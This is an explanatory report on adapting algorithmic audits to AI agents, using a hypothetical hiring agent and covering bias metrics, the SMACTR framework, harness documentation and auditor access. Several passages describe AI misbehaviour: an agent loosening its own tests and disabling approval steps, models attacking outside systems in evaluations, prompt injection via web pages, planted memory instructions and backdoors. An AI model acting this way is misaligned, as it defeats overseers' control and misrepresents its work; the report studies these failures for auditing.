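# Auditing AI agents: how algorithmic audits are being adapted

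## Algorithmic audits and AI agents: the background

An algorithmic audit is a structured examination of an automated system against stated criteria, with findings that other people can check. The system might rank search results, price insurance, classify faces or score job applications. The criteria might come from a law, a technical standard or the auditor's own question, such as whether the system makes more mistakes for one group of people than another. The DRCF, a forum of UK regulators, uses the term "algorithmic audit" for checks of governance paperwork, tests of an algorithm's outputs and inspection of its inner workings.

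Most algorithmic auditing was developed for systems that take a fixed kind of input and return a score, a ranking or a label. In an AI agent, a model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with limited human supervision. It may search the web, send messages and change files, and the result of each action affects the next. How far the older audit methods apply to agents depends on the assumptions behind them.

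### From housing tests to face classifiers

Algorithmic audits descend mainly from research on discrimination, not from accountancy. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed audit studies to detect racial discrimination by landlords, as Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues recount in *Auditing Algorithms* (2014). In a common later version, researchers write CVs that show equal education and experience, randomly assign them names such as Emily and Lakisha, and send them to real employers. If the replies differ by name across many applications, the name is the likely cause, because nothing else differs systematically. The employers do not know they are taking part, which would normally breach research ethics. Urman and colleagues (2024) note that courts have nonetheless held such studies legal, and that researchers often have no other reliable way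 to document the discrimination.

Sandvig and colleagues proposed applying the method to online platforms and described five designs, but did not run any of them. The design closest to the CV test is the "sock puppet" audit, in which a program operates artificial user accounts. In the simplest case, the researcher sets up two accounts that differ in only one attribute and compares what the platform shows to each.

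American Airlines had tilted its SABRE reservation system to list its own flights first, and in 1984 the US Civil Aeronautics Board required such systems to disclose their ranking criteria on request. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that disclosure would achieve much on a modern platform. Reddit had published part of its ranking code, but expert programmers still disagreed in public about what it did, and the people investigating it ended up feeding in data and observing the output. Reading the code alone may also miss harmful behaviour, because such behaviour can arise from the combination of an algorithm and its data. Sandvig and colleagues most favoured paying many ordinary people to run the queries, partly because using automated accounts risked violating the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

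*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested, from outside, three companies' commercial software for labelling a face as male or female. The face collections that researchers then used for testing consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people. In IJB-A, a US government collection, darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of the subjects. A classifier that got a third of those women wrong would lose only about 1.5 percentage points of overall accuracy, so the failure could easily go unnoticed. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a new collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three Nordic countries, and a dermatologist settled the skin-type labels. Although the portraits' steady light and fixed pose made the test easy, the error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women, while it never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

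In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) found that all three companies named in the first audit (IBM, Microsoft and Megvii) released new versions within seven months, and that their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, still had error rates of 31.37% and 22.50% for the same group. This is decent evidence that publicly naming companies leads them to improve their systems, but the retest used the same portraits, so it cannot show how far the gains extended to other faces.

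### Who carries out the audit

*Gender Shades* was an external adversarial audit, in which people outside an organisation examine its product without needing its cooperation. The company cannot choose the research question or suppress the findings. *Outsider Oversight* credits outside audits with successful lawsuits, congressional hearings, voluntary moratoriums and the recall or redesign of deployed algorithms. However, an uninvited auditor usually sees only the system's outputs, and only after the system is in use and may already have harmed someone.

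An internal audit is done by a team within the organisation that builds or uses the system. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) argue for internal audits in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* and set out the stages in their SMACTR framework. Employees can examine training data and intermediate models that a company would withhold from outsiders as trade secrets. They can also raise problems before launch, and can even recommend that the company abandon the product. But their employer has an interest in what they find, and the public has to trust the findings without being able to check them.

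An external cooperative audit tries to get both benefits by bringing in outsiders with the company's consent. The hiring-software company pymetrics opened its system to an academic group, whose page, *Algorithm Audits*, publishes material from the work. The weakness of this approach is that the auditors depend on the company, which decides their level of access and often pays for the audit. Lam, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, think strict conditions can contain this problem: public criteria, accredited auditors, safeguards against conflicts of interest and at least partial publication of results. They work at BABL AI, a firm that performs such audits, so they know the practical difficulties but also have a stake in the answer. They also agree with those who say that an examination without adequate access is not an audit, a definition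 that would exclude much of the adversarial work.

Audit labels are not uniform. Eticas' *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide* (2023) calls an audit "internal" when independent auditors work with the developers, an arrangement also called a cooperative external audit. Readers of an audit report therefore need to know who employed the auditor and what the auditor could access.

### A worked example: scoring CVs in New York

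New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated employment decision tool in the city unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The statute, as Mufson, Moss and Lamm quote it in *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* (2023), covers software that "issues simplified output, including a score, classification, or recommendation" and that substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool substantially assists or replaces discretion if the employer relies on its output alone, weights that output above every other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions.

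Suppose a company in Manhattan receives 1,100 applications for a job. A tool reads each CV and gives it a score from 0 to 100, and everyone who scores 70 or more gets an interview. Of 600 men, 180 reach the threshold, a selection rate of 30%. Of 500 women, 120 reach it, a selection rate of 24%. The auditor then computes the impact ratio, which the rule defines as

impact ratio = selection rate of a category ÷ selection rate of the most selected category.

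For women this gives 0.24 ÷ 0.30 = 0.80. For men, as the most selected category, it is 1.00 by definition.

The auditor repeats the calculation for race and ethnicity and for combinations of sex with race or ethnicity. The combinations can show much larger gaps than sex alone. In the city's worked example, women have a ratio of 0.979 against men, which is close to parity, while Black men have a ratio of 0.806 against white men, the most selected group. When a group is small, a few decisions can change its ratio substantially. The ratio for Native American women in the example is 0.789, but it is based on 17 applicants, and one more interview among them would raise it to about 0.90. The rule lets an auditor leave a category out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as the summary includes the reason and the underlying numbers.

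Some employers use the scores without a cut-off. The auditor then replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, the share of a category that scores above the median of the whole sample. This measure is cruder because, if the employer in practice looks only at the top tenth of candidates, two categories could have equal scoring rates and very unequal chances.

US employment practice has long used a "four-fifths rule", under which a ratio below 0.80 suggests adverse impact. The hypothetical tool has a ratio of exactly 0.80, and would fall just below the threshold with 119 successful women instead of 120. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of official answers to common questions, confirms that the law requires no specific action on the results, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The impact ratio also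 does not explain why the groups' rates differ, or adjust for candidates' qualifications. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Auditing Algorithmic Risk* argues that the proper comparison is between equally qualified candidates, and that people have to argue openly about which qualifications count.

Despite these limits, two auditors with the same records would produce the same table, and that consistency is valuable. Several properties of the CV scorer make it possible. The input is one CV in a known form, and the output is one number that either leads to an interview or does not. The law treats the version as stable, since the one-year limit runs by the calendar and makes sense only if the tool stays much the same throughout the year. Tests are repeatable because the same CV should get the same score tomorrow. The auditor can also examine each decision alone, because the tool's role ends once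 it has issued the score.

### The parts of an agent

Now suppose the company replaces the scorer with an AI agent and tells it to fill four interview slots for an accounting job by Friday.

The agent is built around a model, typically a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. The model cannot open a mailbox by itself. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools and memory and carries out its actions. When the model's output contains a tool call, which is a request to do something outside the model, the harness executes it and adds the result to the model's next input. The tools here are a search of the applicant database, a web search, email and a calendar. The memory holds notes from earlier work. The environment is everything the tools can reach: the current contents of the database, other people's websites, and the candidates,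 who may not reply to email.

One run, meaning one execution of the task from start to finish, might go like this:

1. The harness gives the model the task, the company's hiring policy and a note in memory from last month, which records that the manager liked candidates with retail experience.
2. The model calls the database search, and the harness returns 60 CVs.
3. The model reads 25 of them and picks out five. One of the five CVs has no dates, so the model calls a web search on that candidate.
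4. The search returns a page about another person with the same name, and the model drops the candidate.
5. The agent emails the remaining four. One declines, so the agent searches an outside CV bank and writes to someone who never applied.
6. That person accepts. The agent books four interviews and saves a note that the CV bank gave a quick result.

The whole sequence of inputs, model outputs, tool calls and results is the run's trajectory. An auditor could collect many such runs, count who got interviews and compute impact ratios as before. But the auditor could not tell from the ratios that one candidate lost an interview because of a stranger's web page, or that 35 CVs went unread. The law would also cover only part of the run. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the audit and notice requirements do not apply when an employer uses a tool to scan a CV bank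 or to contact people who have not applied for a specific position. The approach to the outsider in step 5 therefore appears to fall outside the law, although the same agent made it while filling the same four slots.

### Degrees of agency, and who answers for them

The scorer and the agent do related jobs, and there is no sharp line at which software of the first kind turns into the second. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, treat agency as a matter of degree and name four characteristics that tend to increase it, especially in combination:

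- Underspecification is the degree to which a system can accomplish a goal without a concrete specification of how. The hiring agent got a target and a deadline, and nobody told it to consult a CV bank.
- Directness of impact is the degree to which a system's actions affect the world with no human in between. The agent's emails reach candidates before any recruiter has read them.
- Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system acts as if its makers had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective, here four filled slots.
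- Long-term planning is the degree to which a system makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions over a long horizon. The search of the CV bank followed from an earlier refusal.

Chan and colleagues illustrate degrees of agency with a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, opens the papers, follows the references and writes the text. A more agentic system takes the topic and does the rest, and the user may not be able to say which papers it should treat as relevant. Chan and colleagues distinguish agency from autonomy in the everyday sense. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator, but their actions affect only the product in front of them, so they do not count as having agency. The four characteristics have no units or thresholds, so an auditor can use them to describe in what respect one system is more agentic than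 another, but not to calculate a score. Such systems had not yet reached the public on a large scale when Chan and colleagues wrote, but they have since.

Some critics argue that calling software an agent hides the people who built it and profit from it. Chan and colleagues share this worry but defend the term, because people who rule out in advance that a system can have agency will fail to notice when they are handing their own over to it. Agency in this narrow sense does not shift moral responsibility away from humans. They compare the situation to that of an employer, whom a court can hold liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. In the hiring example, responsibility stays with the developer, who built the model or the agent, and the deployer, who put it to use, and an audit has to address its findings to one or both of them. Dividing responsibility between the two is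 harder, and the four characteristics do not determine how to do it.

### Where the old assumptions break

Each property that made the CV scorer easy to audit fails at an identifiable part of the agent:

- **Defined input:** the environment supplies much of what the model reads, and it does so during the run, when web pages and replies arrive that no auditor could have listed beforehand.
- **Defined output:** the tools turn the model's text into emails, bookings and changed files, so no single number captures what the system did.
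- **Stable version:** the memory grows with use, so the agent in month eleven may behave differently even if the developer has left the model untouched.
- **Repeatable tests:** the model can produce a different tool call from the same starting text, and the rest of the run then takes a different course.
- **A decision examined alone:** the harness feeds each result into the next step, so the rejection in step 4 makes sense only beside the search result that came before it.

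## Setting the scope and documenting the agent

The hiring agent has no table of scores for an auditor to examine, so someone first has to decide which actions, parts of the system and people the audit covers, and then collect documents that describe them. SMACTR, the internal audit framework of Raji and colleagues, contains a detailed procedure for this work. It is named for its stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. The artifacts are documents that the auditors or the product team have to produce, and the final audit report brings them together.

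### What SMACTR took from older industries

Raji and colleagues took three practices from aerospace: design checklists, traceability (a record that links each requirement to its source and to the design), and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). In an FMEA, a team lists the ways a proposed design could foreseeably fail and what would follow, then changes the design or prepares a response. Raji and colleagues knew of no earlier use of FMEA on the ethical risks of large production AI systems. They advise against yes/no questions in checklists. A question about how the team assessed a risk is harder to answer without thinking.

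They took from medical devices the idea that a product's risk depends on its intended use. A flat wooden stick is a medical device, in the lowest risk class, if its maker sells it as a tongue depressor, but not if it is sold as an ice-lolly stick. Likewise, an algorithm that identifies cats becomes far riskier when a hospital uses it to identify tumours. US device makers must also keep a design history file, which documents every stage of development and includes a hazard analysis that they update as new risks appear.

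When companies began to automate their accounts in the 1950s, auditors kept using manual procedures and audited "around the computer". In the 1970s, the Equity Funding scandal and the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act pushed companies to build more controls into their accounting systems, which gave auditors more reason to examine those systems directly. Someone who counts an agent's interviews but ignores its tool calls is repeating the early auditors' mistake.

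Raji and colleagues place the audit before launch, while the company can still change or drop the product. They accept that this slows development, and call the process "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical". They illustrate SMACTR, their audit framework, with two invented clients, one wanting a photo booth triggered by smiles and the other a tool to screen for child abuse, so the paper has no data on how many failures such an audit would catch. Aviation's safety record is only indirect evidence that such audits work, since internal audits there operate alongside regulators and outside checks.

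### Scoping: purpose, people and permitted actions

In the scoping stage, the product team supplies a statement of its principles and a product requirements document. The auditors write an ethical review of who the use case is likely to affect and how, and a social impact assessment of how severe the harms could be in that setting. They do little work on the system itself at this stage. Raji and colleagues want independent experts and members of marginalised groups to take part in the review, because developers may not notice their own assumptions. The depth of the work depends on the stakes. A child-welfare screening tool needs a deeper review than a smile detector, because its errors can separate a family or leave a child in danger rather than annoy or exclude some customers.

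All of this carries over to an agent, but the auditors also need to know what the agent may do. The requirements for a CV scorer need no list of forbidden actions, because the scorer can only return a number. The hiring agent has a goal and a set of tools, and the goal of four interviews by Friday rules out very little. Existing documentation does not fill the gap. As *Policy Cards* (2025) points out, it describes how developers trained and tested a system, but not how the system must behave under the rules of a particular deployment. A list for the hiring agent might read:

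- The agent may search the applicant database and one named CV bank, and may propose interview times.
- The agent needs a recruiter's approval before it writes to anyone who has not applied, and before it drops a candidate because of something on the web.
- The agent may not look for information about a candidate's health, religion or family plans, send CVs to outside services, or change its own permissions.

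Each line gives the auditor a criterion that a run either meets or fails. The run described earlier would break the second line twice, once when the agent dropped a candidate because of a namesake's web page and again when it wrote to someone who had never applied. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 30 experts at a three-day workshop. It concludes that organisations cannot measure compliance or attribute faults without explicit boundaries like these.

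The list of affected people also gets longer. The recruiter is the user, and the applicants are the most obvious people affected. But the agent also affects the people whose profiles it reads in a CV bank, the stranger whose web page it uses as evidence and the colleagues whose calendars it fills. People the search never returned are the easiest to forget. They do not appear in the agent's records and will probably never learn that the search took place.

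### Where to draw the boundary

The people the search misses can change the result of the audit. Suppose there are 1,000 qualified accountants in each of two groups, A and B. The agent searches for candidates, messages some of those it finds and books interviews with some of those it messages. The ratio in each row below is group B's rate divided by group A's, the same calculation as New York's impact ratio.

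| Step | Group A | Group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified people | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| Found by the search | 400 (40%) | 300 (30%) | 0.75 |
| Messaged, out of those found | 200 (50%) | 150 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Interviewed, out of those messaged | 40 (20%) | 30 (20%) | 1.00 |
| Interviewed, out of all qualified | 40 (4%) | 30 (3%) | 0.75 |

The ratio for the whole process is the product of the ratios at each step:

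0.75 × 1.00 × 1.00 = 0.75.

An auditor who received records only of the people messaged would compute a ratio of 1.00 and find no disparity. The ratio would be correct but would misrepresent how the company recruits, because in this example the entire gap arises in the search. New York's law does not prevent this mistake, because its audit requirement does not cover scanning a CV bank.

The endpoints alone are not enough either. If both groups had equal prospects, a gap at least as large as 40 interviews against 30 would still appear by chance about 22% of the time. For a gap at least as large as 400 people found against 300, the chance is below one in 100,000. Counts at every step therefore let the auditor detect a gap that the final numbers leave in doubt and see where it arises.

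Small gaps can also compound. If an agent works in three steps and each has a ratio of 0.90, every step passes the four-fifths rule, but the whole process has a ratio of 0.73 and fails. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* that parts that each pass an audit can together cause a violation, and that small discriminatory signals can compound without showing at any single step. Theirs is a position paper and its opening case is hypothetical, but the multiplication above shows that this can happen. A later step can also offset an earlier gap. A ratio of 0.75 in the search followed by 1.33 at the interview step gives 1.00 overall, even though the search still passes over many qualified people in group B.

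So the boundary should run from the first step where the agent influences who gets considered to the last outcome the audit is meant to judge, even if that spans several components or suppliers' products. In practice, the first row of the table is hard to fill in, because the agent's records contain the 700 people it found but not the 2,000 who were qualified. The auditor needs an outside estimate of how many people were qualified, perhaps from a professional register, and any error in that estimate carries through to the ratio.

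### Choosing the questions

Under SMACTR, the audit questions come from the company's declared principles, such as fairness or privacy. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that critics find such principles vague. Auditors can take more specific questions from discrimination audits and from the safety assessments that developers of the most capable AI models conduct.

A discrimination audit compares groups, so its evidence is a difference in rates over many ordinary cases. A frontier-safety assessment examines the worst a system could do, such as helping someone build a weapon, breaking into a computer network or acting outside its authorisation. One occurrence may be enough for a finding, and testers look for unusual conditions that trigger such behaviour.

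In practice, the two kinds of question often end up in different documents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 prominent agents and found that frontier AI companies concentrate on catastrophic risks, autonomy and misuse, while companies that sell agents for office work treat safety mainly as compliance and data security. An employer could therefore build a hiring agent on a well-documented model and a certified platform and still have no evidence about how the agent treats candidates.

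There is some precedent for combining them. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT Agent for fairness as well as for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyber capabilities and autonomy, according to Staufer and colleagues. Jenkins and colleagues also count socially discriminatory outcomes as breaches alongside security violations. One scope can hold both sets of questions because both depend on the same tools, permissions and memory, and both need records of the same runs. For the hiring agent, it might look like this:

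| Part of the run | Question about discrimination | Question about safety |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for candidates | Does the search find qualified people in each group at similar rates? | Can the agent open personnel files that the task does not require? |
| Reading web pages | Do signs of age or religion affect who stays on the list? | Can hidden text on a page redirect the agent? |
| Sending messages | Do both groups get equally useful invitations? | Can the agent send confidential data to an outsider? |
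| Saving notes to memory | Does a manager's past preference shift later shortlists? | Can a planted instruction survive into later runs? |
| Nearing the deadline | Do candidates with caring duties lose out on short-notice slots? | Does the agent bypass an approval step to fill the slots? |

Discrimination and forbidden actions need different pass criteria. A discrimination question needs a measure over many runs and a threshold. For a forbidden action, the scope might count one confirmed case as a failure. Some events fall into both categories, such as a planted instruction that makes the agent drop every applicant from one university.

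A broad scope may produce a shallow audit, since few people are expert in both employment statistics and breaking into software. Auditors can partly address this by leaving some questions out and saying so in the scope. An auditor of a hiring agent could rely on the model developer's own tests for weapons knowledge and focus on what the agent could do with its email account and database access. The scope should then record that the auditor accepted the developer's result without checking it.

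### Mapping the agent and its failures

In the mapping stage, the auditors find out who built the system and how its parts fit together. They produce a stakeholder map, a list of contacts, a map of the development process and an overview of the engineering. They also review the existing design history and write up interviews with the engineers. The interviews matter because, as Raji and colleagues explain, decisions that make sense in each team's own context may still cause problems when combined. The auditors also begin the failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) at this stage.

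For an agent, the engineering overview has to include an inventory of everything it can use or reach:

- the tools, and whether each one only reads data or can also change it
- the credentials behind each tool, and whose account they belong to
- the memory stores, who can write to them and how long entries last
- the systems the agent can reach indirectly, through another agent or an outside service

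For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten people who work on AI governance in large companies. Nearly all agreed that explaining a company's agents has to start with an inventory of the agents, their owners and where they run. Ten interviews is a small sample, and Elsayed and Jones both work for Credo AI, an AI governance company, so they have a stake in this finding.

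The interviews also showed that an agent's access can be too broad, because it usually runs with the access rights of the person who created it. One interviewee in healthcare described how a colleague without access to patient records could get at them by using an agent made by someone with access. In the hiring example, an agent set up by the head of personnel might be able to read salaries and sick notes although its task only needs CVs. The people Elsayed and Jones interviewed therefore want evidence of "least privilege", meaning that the agent has no more access than its task requires. They also want dependency graphs, which show the tools and other agents that an agent connects to, and what those connect to in turn.

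Permissions need a separate entry from the sandbox, which is the technical barrier around the files, networks and processes an agent can reach. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) points out that either can fail without the other. An agent can delete valuable files inside an intact sandbox because nobody required approval for deletions, and an approval rule cannot contain a process that has already escaped the sandbox. If a supplier's documents mention only a "security layer", the auditor cannot tell which of these failures is possible.

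The FMEA still works well for failures that someone can foresee. For the hiring agent, one entry could list the web search as the step, a page about someone else with the same name as the failure, and an undeserved rejection as the effect. It would also note that the candidate cannot detect the mistake. One remedy is to require two matching details, such as employer and city, before the agent uses a page. The team should also write entries for information passed between steps, because an error in a search result may become harmful only after the agent saves it to memory. No list will cover every sequence of actions, so Raji and colleagues' advice to add open "what if" questions is more important for an agent than for a scorer.

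### Collecting documents: model cards, datasheets and the harness

Artifact collection begins with a checklist of the documents that the development process should have produced. If some are missing, the auditors may require the product team to write them or may write them themselves. Raji and colleagues rely especially on model cards and datasheets.

A model card describes a trained model's intended use, how its developers built it, the data they evaluated it on, its known risks and its performance for different demographic groups. A datasheet describes a dataset, including how the data were collected, whether they relate to people and whether an ethical review took place. In the photo-booth example, the datasheet shows that 77.8% of the people in the training images are 45 or younger, and the model card includes a warning against treating a smile as proof of a good mood. The auditors can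 use both to decide what to test.

The hiring agent's auditors would want both documents for the underlying model. But neither would show them the harness, which Gertler and colleagues divide into eight components:

- orchestration and planning, which includes the rule for when to stop
- context and memory
- interfaces to tools
- standing instructions, such as the company's hiring policy
- the sandbox
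- the permission model
- checks on outputs, and logs
- the runtime, which handles retries and time limits

There is good evidence that these components affect performance, but less evidence that they affect safety. Gertler and colleagues cite a test of 50 mobile-software tasks on which the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. That difference is only five tasks. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has a more informative comparison. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro, six leading models in one standard harness scored within 4.9 percentage points of each other. Moving Claude Opus 4.5 from that harness to Claude Code raised its score by 9.5 points, from 45.9% to 55.4%.

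On safety, Gertler and colleagues cite experiments that OpenAI ran after its models attacked outside systems during evaluations in July 2026. OpenAI reported that the models' measured tendency to compromise systems outside their task could be more than a hundred times lower in a production harness with its system prompt than in the research setting. The result is preliminary, comes from the developer and applies to one evaluation. But if effects even a tenth as large are common, an employer can learn little about the safety of the agent it runs from a test of the model alone. None of these comparisons measured discrimination, so it is still unknown how much a harness can change an impact ratio.

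The practitioners whom Elsayed and Jones interviewed want an "agent card" to accompany the model card. It would name the agent's owner, list the tools and other agents it interacts with, state its level of autonomy and include evidence of least privilege. The term already has another meaning in the Agent2Agent protocol, a standard that lets agents from different makers work together. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) describes that kind of agent card as a file that other software reads to learn what an agent can do and how to contact it. The publisher can sign the file to help readers confirm who issued it and that nobody has altered it, but a valid signature is not evidence that the agent behaves as described.

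Even a complete card describes the agent at only one moment, so an auditor also needs to know which settings were in force during a particular run. *Auditable Agents* (2026) sets out five conditions for judging whether the stored evidence could support a verdict afterwards.

### What developers disclose

An employer that buys an agent depends on its supplier for much of this material. The 2025 AI Agent Index is the best available count of what suppliers publish. Staufer and colleagues started from 95 candidate products and kept 30 that were highly agentic, prominent, publicly available and general-purpose. Twelve were chat applications, 13 were platforms for business tasks and five worked mainly through a browser or a device's screen. For each agent, the researchers filled in 45 fields from public sources up to 31 December 2025, including its memory, the actions it can take and which of them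 need a user's approval. They then gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

No information was found for 227 of the 1,350 fields, or 17%. The gaps were much larger for safety, where 135 of 240 fields, or 56%, were empty. Business platforms, which an employer would probably use to build a hiring agent, had the highest share of empty safety fields at 66%, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat applications.

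Some of the individual counts bear directly on an audit:

- 25 of the 30 agents had no published results from internal safety tests.
- 3 had documented testing by a third party.
- 9 had no documented guardrails against harmful actions.
- 21 had no documented default for telling users or other people that they are dealing with an AI.
- 4 had a system card, a published safety report, specific to the agent: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

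Even the last figure may be too high, because the index's entry for Claude Code lists a section of the system card for the model Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent's safety evaluation.

The counts measure what developers have published, so an empty field does not prove that a developer did no testing. Staufer and colleagues therefore kept "none found" separate from "none". They did not test the agents, and they left out products built for a single field, so specialised recruitment agents do not appear. Some suppliers may have published more since the cut-off, and a large customer may obtain more information under contract.

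Better publishing by suppliers would solve only part of the problem, as the index's case study of HubSpot Breeze shows. Businesses use Breeze to assemble their own agents without being able to inspect the model, and HubSpot cannot foresee every use. An employer that builds a hiring agent this way has to write the list of permitted actions, the inventory of credentials and the FMEA itself, because nobody else knows how it has configured the agent. Gertler and colleagues add that current AI laws include relevant documentation duties but do not prescribe a common record of the harness.

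### Testing and reflection

Testing produces results and an ethical risk analysis chart, which rates each risk as high, medium or low according to its likelihood and severity. Auditors use the FMEA to decide what to test first. Raji and colleagues suggest testing the smile detector with images designed to confuse it, and the child-abuse tool with varied family profiles that might reveal a learned link with race or income. Auditors of an agent can set priorities in the same way, but each test should be a whole run in a stated harness, with the agent's tools connected and its memory in a known condition. In the hiring example, the failure occurs during the search, so a test that only asks the model to rank two CVs would miss it.

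In the reflection stage, the auditors compare the results with the expectations from scoping. They complete the FMEA and the risk analysis, draw up a remediation plan with the engineers, and write a summary report. They also assemble an algorithmic design history file, modelled on the one used for medical devices, so that later readers can reconstruct the main decisions. For an agent, the file should include each version of the instructions, tool list and permissions.

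Agents offer more remedies than classifiers. If the search disadvantages group B, the employer can change the query, add another CV bank or have a recruiter review the list, all without retraining the model. The remediation plan should assign each remedy to the developer or the deployer, because the employer cannot retrain the model and the developer cannot revoke the employer's credentials. For both kinds of system, SMACTR leaves open how close to parity is close enough. Raji and colleagues raise the question but say only that the field could develop risk thresholds like those in safety engineering.

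### When a change calls for a new audit

A single change of settings can make a sound audit out of date. Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, reviewed 13 audit and assurance frameworks, including SMACTR, and criticised them as centred on documents and poorly suited to continuous monitoring. They propose continuous automated checks. Their framework scored well on a benchmark they had designed, which is weak evidence that it works better. Their criticism is slightly unfair to SMACTR, since Raji and colleagues recommend further adversarial testing after launch, but SMACTR does not specify which changes should reopen an audit.

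Small changes can have measurable effects. Zhang and colleagues report that adding one search tool to an otherwise identical system raised coding scores by about two points, enough to reverse the order of two models. In another case, cutting the number of tools from 15 to two raised the success rate from 80% to 100%, so removing a tool is also a change worth checking. For the hiring agent, the scope could set these triggers in advance:

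| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model or model version | All tests of outcomes and forbidden actions |
| New instructions or hiring policy | Counts at every step, and tests of the rules that changed |
| Tool added, removed or altered | The inventory, the FMEA, and runs that can use the tool |
| Wider permission or fewer approvals | The scoping decisions, then tests of the new powers |
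| Growth of memory | A sample of runs at fixed intervals, since memory changes all the time |

Repeating everything after every edit would be too expensive for most deployers. The division of work in the table is a judgement that no study has tested. Jenkins and colleagues list three open research questions: what evidence should justify recertification, who may suspend an approval, and how oversight should change when an agent gets an update or a new tool.

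Triggers also depend on someone noticing the change. In a "rug-pull" attack, a tool changes after the deployer has vetted it but remains trusted. Gertler and colleagues also describe an agent that edits its own harness: it loosens a test so that incomplete work passes, lets a tool change files, and then switches off the approval step for that tool. A reviewer might accept any one of these edits, although together they remove most of the control over the agent. The deployer therefore needs to compare the current configuration with the one the auditors examined, as well as with yesterday's version.

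## Getting access to the system and its operation

Auditors can examine only the parts of an agent that somebody lets them see, and several companies may hold those parts. For the hiring agent, the developer keeps the model, the employer keeps the emails, and the CV bank keeps its own record of what it returned to each search. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access:

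- With black-box access, auditors choose inputs, send them to the system and study the outputs.
- Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words.
- White-box access opens the whole model. Auditors can see its weights (the numbers set in training), its activations (the values it computes from an input) and its gradients (how small changes would affect the result). They can also fine-tune it, meaning train it further.
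- Outside-the-box access covers information about development and deployment, such as source code, training data, documentation, internal test results and help from staff.

The last kind of access can't be ranked above or below the others, because an auditor could have all of a model's weights and still not know what data the developer used or which problems the developer's own tests had found.

### Why queries alone fall short

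A model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so auditors with black-box access have to guess which ones matter. They can easily miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. If an agent breaks no rules in 300 independent runs, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that it would break a rule in at most about 1% of similar runs, but can say very little about runs that differ from the tests.

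Querying a system also doesn't show which component produced a result. A harmless answer may come from the model itself or from a filter that caught a harmful one. The UK government's AI Security Institute could tell these cases apart in 2025 when it tested safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave it model variants without certain guardrails, switched off selected mitigations and let it read the chain of thought (written intermediate reasoning) of the models that monitor for misuse.

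Asking a language model to explain an answer is a poor substitute for access to the system, because its explanations tend not to match how it reached the answer. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

Casper and colleagues argue that the other kinds of access address these problems. With gradients, auditors can search systematically for inputs that make a model fail, including apparent nonsense that a human tester would be unlikely to think of. Attackers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using white-box access to openly available models, then tried the same attacks on the closed ones. Fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo most of a model's safety training, revealing abilities that the developer suppressed but did not remove. Researchers who examined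 widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

This argument is strong for audits concerned with the worst a system might do, but weaker for audits in general. Casper and colleagues note that black-box attacks compete well with white-box ones on language models, and that methods for interpreting a model's internals are imperfect. In one of their examples, auditors want to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. If a classifier cannot recover a user's politics from the model's internal representations, that is evidence that the model does not adjust its answers to them, but it could also mean that the classifier is weak. Three of the paper's contributors worked at Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation that has since negotiated inside access to OpenAI, so they had some stake in the conclusion.

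### Security, trade secrets and cost

Developers object that deeper access could leak their trade secrets or the model itself, which criminals could then misuse. Casper and colleagues offer three kinds of safeguard. A developer can let auditors analyze the model remotely without copying its weights, or give them a mock model for writing tests and then run those tests on the real one. It can bring auditors into a secure room on its premises, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into nuclear facilities. It can also bind auditors with confidentiality agreements and rules on conflicts of interest, as in financial auditing.

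Remote access can be hard to secure. Sharing a small subset of the weights is probably safe, but sharing the products of weights and activations might let someone reconstruct the model. Casper and colleagues therefore want a process for adjudicating disputes over particular requests.

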